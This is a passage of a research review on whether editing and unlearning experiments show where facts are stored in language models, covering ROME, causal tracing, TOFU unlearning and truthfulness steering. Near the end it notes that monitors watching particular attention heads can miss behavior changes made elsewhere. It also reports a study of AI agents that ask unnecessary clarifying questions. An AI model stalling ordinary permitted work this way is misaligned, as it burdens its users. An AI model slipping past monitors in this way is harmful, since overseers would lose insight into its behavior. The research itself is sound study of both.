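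In the unedited model, the first hint of the right answer came at layer 39, where "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", was the eighth most likely token. "South" became the most likely token at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the most likely token at layer 24.

Benz and colleagues report a difference of 15 layers between the point where "Germany" ranks first and the first hint of South Africa. The difference is 18 layers when measured between the points where each country ranks first. They conclude that the model doesn't treat the new birthplace like a fact it learned in training. Editing at the traced layer gave similar results, so placing the edit there did not make the new fact behave more naturally.

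The early appearance of "Germany" is consistent with an override, since ROME optimizes for a value strong enough to outrank the old answer, but strength alone could also explain it, because a very strong signal would reach first place sooner than a weak one even if both followed the same path. One way to check would be to use ROME to reinforce "South Africa" and see whether that answer also surfaces by layer 24. Another would be to weaken the Germany edit until the final probability of "Germany" matches what the unedited model gave "South Africa", then see whether "Germany" still appears early.

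The tool's other example is inconclusive. After an edit at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 that makes Berlin the capital of Madagascar, "Berlin" ranks first from layer 23 onward. Benz and colleagues don't report at which layer the original capital appears in that model, so we can't compare the two.

### Does tracing find the wrong kind of component?

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes between components that look up a fact, by adding the right attributes to the subject's vector, and components that later extract the answer from that vector. The paper suggests that tracing may favor the extraction components, whereas the explanations so far assume that it finds the layers that supply the fact. Extraction components have a large and direct influence on the output, so a method that ranks components by their effect on the answer may select them first. Editing them would leave the fact in place.

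To check this, the paper counted how many lookup and extraction weights each method would modify in a CounterFact editing task. Causal tracing covered a larger proportion of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. But so did editing with no localization, which suggests the imbalance isn't specific to tracing. The paper calls the count an approximate measure, and it depends on correctly sorting the components into lookup and extraction.

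This explanation also fits the GPT-J results less well than the override explanation does. If edits worked only where the model looks up the fact, ROME should have failed at many of the layers tested, but it failed only at the last one. The distinction may matter more for how well an edit still works after the prompt is reworded or the model is trained further than for whether it changes the answer to the original prompt.

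### Which tests would separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different predictions about editing a layer that can't contain the fact. An experimenter could create such a layer by replacing the output matrix of one middle MLP layer with random numbers of a similar size. Models usually still work without a single middle layer, so the altered model should still give most facts correctly, and the experimenter could exclude the facts it gets wrong.

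| Explanation | Facts with concentrated traces | ROME in a layer with random output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every layer holds part of each fact | Edits should work best at the traced layers | Should fail |
| An edit overrides the other layers | Edits can work elsewhere | Should work |
| An edit opens a dormant route | Edits can work elsewhere | Should work, mainly through disconnected directions |
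| Tracing favors extraction over lookup | Edits should work best at the lookup layers, wherever the trace peaks | Should fail |

The other candidate explanation, measurement error, does not imply any particular result for random weights. Makelov and colleagues have used random weights only for patching in the name task, but extending the test to ROME edits of facts would take fairly little compute. The test should include paraphrase scores, because an edit to a random matrix might change only the answer to the original prompt. If the paraphrase scores were much lower than in the intact layer, the layer's learned weights would matter for how well an edit generalizes, even if they don't matter for changing the original answer.

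An edit could override a fact through a dormant route, but it could also do so without one, for example by changing the subject's vector so much that the later layers look up something else. To tell these apart when the edit is below the traced layers, an experimenter could save the traced layers' MLP outputs from the unedited model and insert them into a run of the edited one. If the edited model still gives the new answer, the edit outweighs the old information. If it returns to the old answer, the edit worked by changing what the traced layers compute.

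Nobody has yet connected the Makelov account to individual facts. A test could calculate, for each fact and layer, how much of a ROME edit's response to the subject comes from disconnected directions. If dormant routes explain the mismatch, this share should be largest at layers where the fact has little or no tracing effect, and smaller where the layer's own output already carried the old answer. The calculation should use the response itself, v · x, because the rewrite scores without the disconnected part were all too close to zero to show differences between facts.

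## What does a successful edit show about where a fact is stored?

Researchers often find a component that seems to store a fact, edit that component, and take a changed answer as confirmation that the fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues did this with ROME, and Hase and colleagues list 14 studies that use this kind of check on neurons, layers or directions in a model's internal vectors.

A successful edit at the traced layer does not show whether edits work better where the localization is stronger, whether that layer has to be edited to change the model's answer, or whether it is the best layer to edit. In GPT-J, edits worked barely better where the localization was stronger, no single layer had to be edited, and the traced layer was often not the best one.

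How much a success should count depends on how often edits succeed in the wrong place. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{here}\mid\text{works})}{P(\text{elsewhere}\mid\text{works})} = \frac{P(\text{here})}{P(\text{elsewhere})}\times\frac{P(\text{works}\mid\text{here})}{P(\text{works}\mid\text{elsewhere})}$$

A successful edit at one layer is little evidence that the layer stores the fact until the experimenter has tried the same edit at other layers. Suppose edits work 99 percent of the time at the layer that stores the fact and 97 percent of the time at other layers. These numbers are invented, but they resemble ROME's scores in GPT-J. Someone who gave a layer a 20 percent chance of storing the fact should raise that to only 20.3 percent after a successful edit there. If edits at other layers worked just 30 percent of the time, the same success would raise it to 45 percent.

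A change in probability that leaves the answer the same is even weaker evidence of where a fact is stored. Niu and colleagues examined knowledge neurons, single MLP units that some researchers think store facts. Editing these neurons shifted the model's probabilities, often without changing its final answer. The rate at which edits produced the intended answer ranged from 1.66 to 47.86 percent. They also found single neurons that influence grammar, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, but editing those didn't overturn the model's choices either. They conclude that the size of a probability shift does not measure how much knowledge a neuron stores.

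### Truthfulness and random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example in which seemingly very strong evidence from editing turns out to be worthless. They studied a behavior, truthfulness, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of its 32 layers). Their test questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

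They began by repeating an earlier method called Inference-Time Intervention. For each head, the method trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether an answer is true or false. It selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, it pushes each selected head's output in the direction that separates true answers from false ones on average.

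Wang and Veitch compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. They scored the model's answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, so a model couldn't do well just by avoiding the question. Pushing the selected heads led to much higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), while pushing random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

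But the method uses the same measurements to choose the heads and to design the edits. Where a probe is inaccurate, the estimated direction is also likely to be poor. Bad edits, rather than the choice of heads, might therefore explain why the random heads failed.

To separate these possibilities, Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each location. They trained on pairs of true and false answers to make the true ones relatively more probable, while restricting what the training could change. The edited layer adds a new term to the residual stream r:

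$$r_{new} = r_{old} + (a\cdot o)\sum_{h\in S} W_h b_h$$

Here o is the combined output of all the layer's heads, S is the set of heads chosen for editing, and W_h is the part of the attention output matrix that belongs to head h. Training finds a, which sets how strongly the edit responds to the current text, and b, which sets what the edit adds through each chosen head.

With these optimized edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices in every layer, which gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness. But many of the random sets did as well too, including sets that had seemed useless before. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five matched the full fine-tuning, though none of those five had an accurate probe.

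Five out of 24 is about 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 40 percent. If the sample is representative, between roughly 95 and 415 of the model's 1,024 heads would each be enough to control truthfulness, so controlling truthfulness through one head doesn't show that the model encodes it only there.

Comparing the best edit at each place is fairer than comparing simple edits, because when a simple edit fails at a random head, we don't know whether the head was the wrong place or the edit was too weak. But a sufficiently powerful optimizer may find successful edits almost everywhere, and then success can't distinguish between places. Comparing optimized edits is therefore a good way to refute the claim that a place is special, but it doesn't reliably show where information is stored.

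The single-head edits are also less local than they sound. The restriction applies only to *b*, so the edit can add information only through the chosen head, but *a* still responds to the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit could therefore detect something another head computed and use the chosen head only to pass on the result.

The selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, but they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence of localization either.

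Their result concerns a general tendency, and a fact may be different. Many changes could make a model more truthful, such as a shift toward cautious answers, whereas changing where the model says the Eiffel Tower is requires a response to one particular subject. The experiment shows that an edit can work as well as possible at a place with no special connection to the behavior, but it can't show that facts lack a location.

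### Unlearning in places known to store the facts

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain where a fact is stored, so a prediction could fail because the localization method identified the wrong place. Lee and colleagues removed this uncertainty by putting facts in known places and then trying to unlearn them.

Lee and colleagues first tested three existing methods for choosing which weights to change. The model had to forget 10 percent of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. Each method ranked the columns of the MLP output matrices, the "values" in the memory view of MLP layers, by their relevance to the facts to be forgotten. Unlearning could change only the top 10 percent of columns. The researchers also ran the same unlearning on random columns for comparison.

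Unlearning usually damages other knowledge too, and a method can look good just because it was stopped at a convenient moment. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions and measured forgetting and retention for each blend. The trade-off score in the table is the area under the resulting curve. The second score measures forgetting at the point where general performance on TOFU has fallen to 95 percent of its original level. Higher is better for both scores, so −14 is better than −16.

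| Columns chosen by | Llama 3.1: trade-off | Llama 3.1: forgetting at 95% | OLMo 2: trade-off | OLMo 2: forgetting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random choice ranked first in every column, though its lead of 0.004 over WAGLE in Llama 3.1 is within the noise. In follow-up tests with fewer columns or a different unlearning objective, WAGLE had a slightly better trade-off than random choice but still produced less forgetting at the 95 percent point.

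In the controlled experiment, Lee and colleagues first trained a model on the facts it should keep, using all its weights. They then trained it on the facts it would later have to forget, changing only a random 10 percent of the columns. Finally, they made the model unlearn those facts by changing either the same columns or a different random 10 percent.

Knowing the right columns made no detectable difference. Across two models, four unlearning methods and two scores, every p-value was above 0.3. On the published averages, the true location did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and the random one in seven, about what chance would give. A smaller test on synthetic personal records gave the same result, with trade-off scores of 0.482 for the true location and 0.473 for the random one.

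Lee and colleagues also trained the model to reproduce, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of the version that had never learned the facts. They did this because the unlearning methods adjust the weights according to the model's final output, which might be too indirect to benefit from the right location. Changing the wrong columns reproduced the MLP outputs about as well as changing the right ones. This is consistent with the idea that other weights can compensate for what a particular layer contributes.

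Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also placed synthetic facts in known locations, this time in Qwen2.5-7B. The two possible locations were the model's own weights and a LoRA adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added to the model. A localization score identified the right location almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet unlearning worked better at the storage location for only 17 of 36 facts.

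The figure of 17 follows almost automatically from another result, that changing the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts. If half the facts were in each location, the better place to intervene had to match the storage location about half the time. As with edit layers in GPT-J, one place was generally better to change regardless of where the fact was. Qian and colleagues conclude only that localization isn't enough for choosing which weights to update, not that it is uninformative.

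### Evidence that the right place helps

*Mechanistic Unlearning* tested edits on more than the original prompt and found a clear benefit from choosing the right components. It compared editing fact-lookup MLP layers with editing components chosen by causal tracing or at random, and with fine-tuning the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random edits covered the same number of weights.

The main experiments edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to change the sports they gave for athletes. To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. After the edits, they asked the models about the athletes again with multiple-choice questions. Models edited at the lookup layers gave the new sport more often than the other edited models, by a margin of more than 40 percent.

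The researchers also retrained each edited model on the original sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. If an edit had only hidden the old answers, this retraining might bring them back for the other half too. Up to 63 percent of the forgotten information returned after tracing-based edits, compared with about 20 percent after edits at the lookup layers.

A third test used probes to look for the original sport inside the edited models. The probes detected it least after lookup edits. This test is less independent, because probes were also used to choose the layers to edit. The multiple-choice and retraining tests don't have this problem.

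The benefit varied by task. When the researchers changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most choices of components performed about equally, though the lookup layers did slightly better on the multiple-choice test. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers did best on multiple-choice questions and paraphrases, but retraining brought back almost none of the removed facts for any choice of components, so it couldn't show whether one choice removed facts more thoroughly. The results also don't support using causal tracing to choose where to edit, since tracing-based edits often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

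*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested durability in models where the storage location was known. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of synthetic people. They divided the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. The details of three groups were to be forgotten and those of the other three kept.

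They then measured how precisely each unlearning method had changed the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On email addresses in the smaller model, a method called SimNPO scored only 0.515, while an "oracle" method that was told which weights to change scored 0.915. But judging by the model's answers, SimNPO made it forget the addresses almost as well as the oracle did. SimNPO suppressed the information without concentrating its changes on the weights that stored it, so a successful edit does not show where a fact is stored.

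The oracle's advantage appeared when the researchers tried to recover the unlearned information. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's details and then made 200 attempts to extract the forgotten details. The oracle-edited models leaked the fewest email addresses. For numerical fields, however, the oracle and SimNPO resisted extraction equally well, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after unlearning with MemFlex.

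The oracle used a different unlearning objective from SimNPO. The main results don't compare the oracle with the same objective applied to random weights, so we can't tell how much of its durability came from the location and how much from the objective. Lee and colleagues did make that comparison, but they didn't try to bring the facts back.

Attribution sometimes helps without a retraining test as well. *GROM* (2026), a paper on a fast unlearning method, compared a band of layers chosen by attribution with the same number of random layers. The chosen band did better on all four benchmarks. The smallest margin was 0.042, and in the most extreme case the random version collapsed completely. But the paper drew its random layers only once, and they weren't adjacent, unlike the layers in the chosen band. A bad draw or the gaps between layers could explain part of the difference.

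### How the measure of success affects the answer

The studies that seem to contradict each other mostly measured different things.

| Study | Places compared | Measure of success | Did the indicated place help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Known storage site and random site | Balance of forgetting and retention | No |
| Qian and colleagues | Model weights and adapter | Forgetting minus damage | No |
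| *Mechanistic Unlearning* | Lookup layers, traced components, random components, whole model | Multiple choice, retraining, probes | Usually |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Known storage site and sites changed by other methods | Leaks after retraining | For email addresses, not for numerical fields |
| *GROM* | Attributed layers and one random set | Unlearning benchmarks | Yes |

The two studies that found no benefit from targeting known storage sites tested the model right after unlearning. The two that tried to recover the old information found at least some benefit. We would expect this if edits in many places can suppress an answer, but removing the information requires changing the weights that store it.

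Only a few studies support the pattern, and they differ in their models, data, unlearning methods and measures. Adding a retraining test to the experiment by Lee and colleagues would be a much better check, because the two conditions would differ only in location.

### What a good edit adds, and what a failed one takes away

An edit that generalizes to rewordings and leaves similar subjects alone is better evidence of where a fact is stored than one that changes a single answer. An edit meant to move Gazi University to Glasgow could make the model output "Glasgow" after one exact prompt by relying on some feature of the wording. For the model to output "Glasgow" across many wordings and still place the Turkish Historical Society in Ankara, the edit has to apply specifically to Gazi University and change the information later layers use about it. Fewer places in the model allow this, so a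 successful edit of this kind rules out more alternatives.

But information about the subject might only pass through the edited layer. An edit there could respond to the subject's name and change that information before it reaches the answer, even if the layer never stored the fact. In the dormant-direction account, the layer may not even have used the information before the edit. Makelov and colleagues didn't test this account on paraphrases.

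If tracing and editing answer different questions, a successful edit can't confirm a tracing result, just as a failed one can't refute it. Hase and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that in this case editing experiments "will not provide further evidence for localization conclusions". Anyone who wants to count successful edits as support for a claim about where a fact is stored has to say in advance which failed edits would count against that claim.

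### What would count as evidence of storage

Wang and Veitch describe a range of meanings for localization. In the weakest sense, it means only that an edit at a place can change the behavior, which any successful edit proves by definition. In the strongest, it means that the place is unique, or at least necessary. They allow that useful meanings may lie in between, but see none in which a place can be special yet no better than a random alternative.

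A claim about storage should therefore start with random controls. The controls should have the same number of weights and the same freedom to optimize, and there should be many of them. If the chosen place is really no better than random, the chance that it beats all of k random places is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

which is one half for a single control and 5 percent for 19. Controls should also match the chosen place in other respects, such as depth and whether the layers are adjacent. Otherwise, a middle layer may win just because random draws include the last layer, where ROME can't work.

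To test whether a model needs the weights that supposedly store a fact, the experimenter disables them instead of editing them. The model should then lose the fact, even when the question is reworded and after brief retraining on other facts, but still recall unrelated facts. Disabling a model's first layer makes it fail at nearly everything, which shows that the model needs the layer but not that the layer stores any particular fact.

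Testing whether a component is necessary can also miss places where a fact is stored. If a model stores two copies of a fact, disabling either one leaves the answer intact, so neither looks necessary. Disabling both would reveal them, but the experimenter has to know which combination to try.

Testing implied facts shows whether an edit changed more than one association. If an edit changes an actress's mother tongue from French to English, the model should also answer "English" when the prompt identifies her only by one of her films. Current edits often fail such tests, even at the best layer. Failure doesn't prove that the edit was in the wrong place, because the model may store the related facts separately. But if an edit carried over to many implied facts and equally optimized edits elsewhere did not, that would be strong evidence that the place matters to how the model represents the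 subject.

Researchers can test localization methods on models whose facts were placed in known weights. Boglioni and colleagues point out that comparing one attribution method with another measures only whether they agree, and both could be wrong. Using known weights avoids this problem. But training confined to a small set of weights may store facts differently from ordinary training, which can change every weight. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own experiment.

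### What this means for fixing models

Hase and colleagues conclude that a better understanding of how models work "may not always translate to insights about how to best change their ...". They still think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point. The lookup edits in *Mechanistic Unlearning* are a plausible example of it helping.

Successful edits at a set of heads aren't a reason to trust a monitor that watches those heads. Suppose a developer watches the 16 heads whose probes best distinguish true answers from false ones. Wang and Veitch's experiment shows that changes at other heads can make the model more truthful, and they conclude that such a localization gives no way of monitoring the model's behavior. The monitor may still be useful if it detects the relevant behavior in practice.

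In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) show how localization can help with one kind of fix but not another. They studied AI agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, an agent told to ship the draft addressed to Sam might ask which draft the user means, even though there is only one such draft. The experiments used five models from different families in a small artificial environment.

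In all five, the researchers found a direction in the residual stream that controlled the decision to ask. Changing the model's state along that direction at one depth turned 72 to 100 percent of the unnecessary questions into correct actions, while random directions changed at most one case. The edit passes the random-control test, though the researchers used a fixed procedure rather than the best possible edit for each direction.

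Zavattari and colleagues then tried to make the fix permanent by training a LoRA adapter only in the layers they had identified. For comparison, they trained on the same corrections without using the localization. The localized version was reliably better in one model, Qwen2.5-3B, and worse in three. In the fifth, Phi-4, the outcome changed between repeated runs. They twice wrote down a rule to predict which models would benefit, and both rules failed on new models.

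The localization was more useful for temporary corrections. A system that changed the model's state only when it was about to ask an unnecessary question removed most of the simulated burden on a human supervisor, while an instruction in the prompt increased it. The localization also helped with diagnosis. In four of the five models, the internal state correctly represented the request as clear even when the agent asked a question, and changing that representation did not affect whether it asked. Training those models to recognize clear requests would therefore have targeted an ability they already had.
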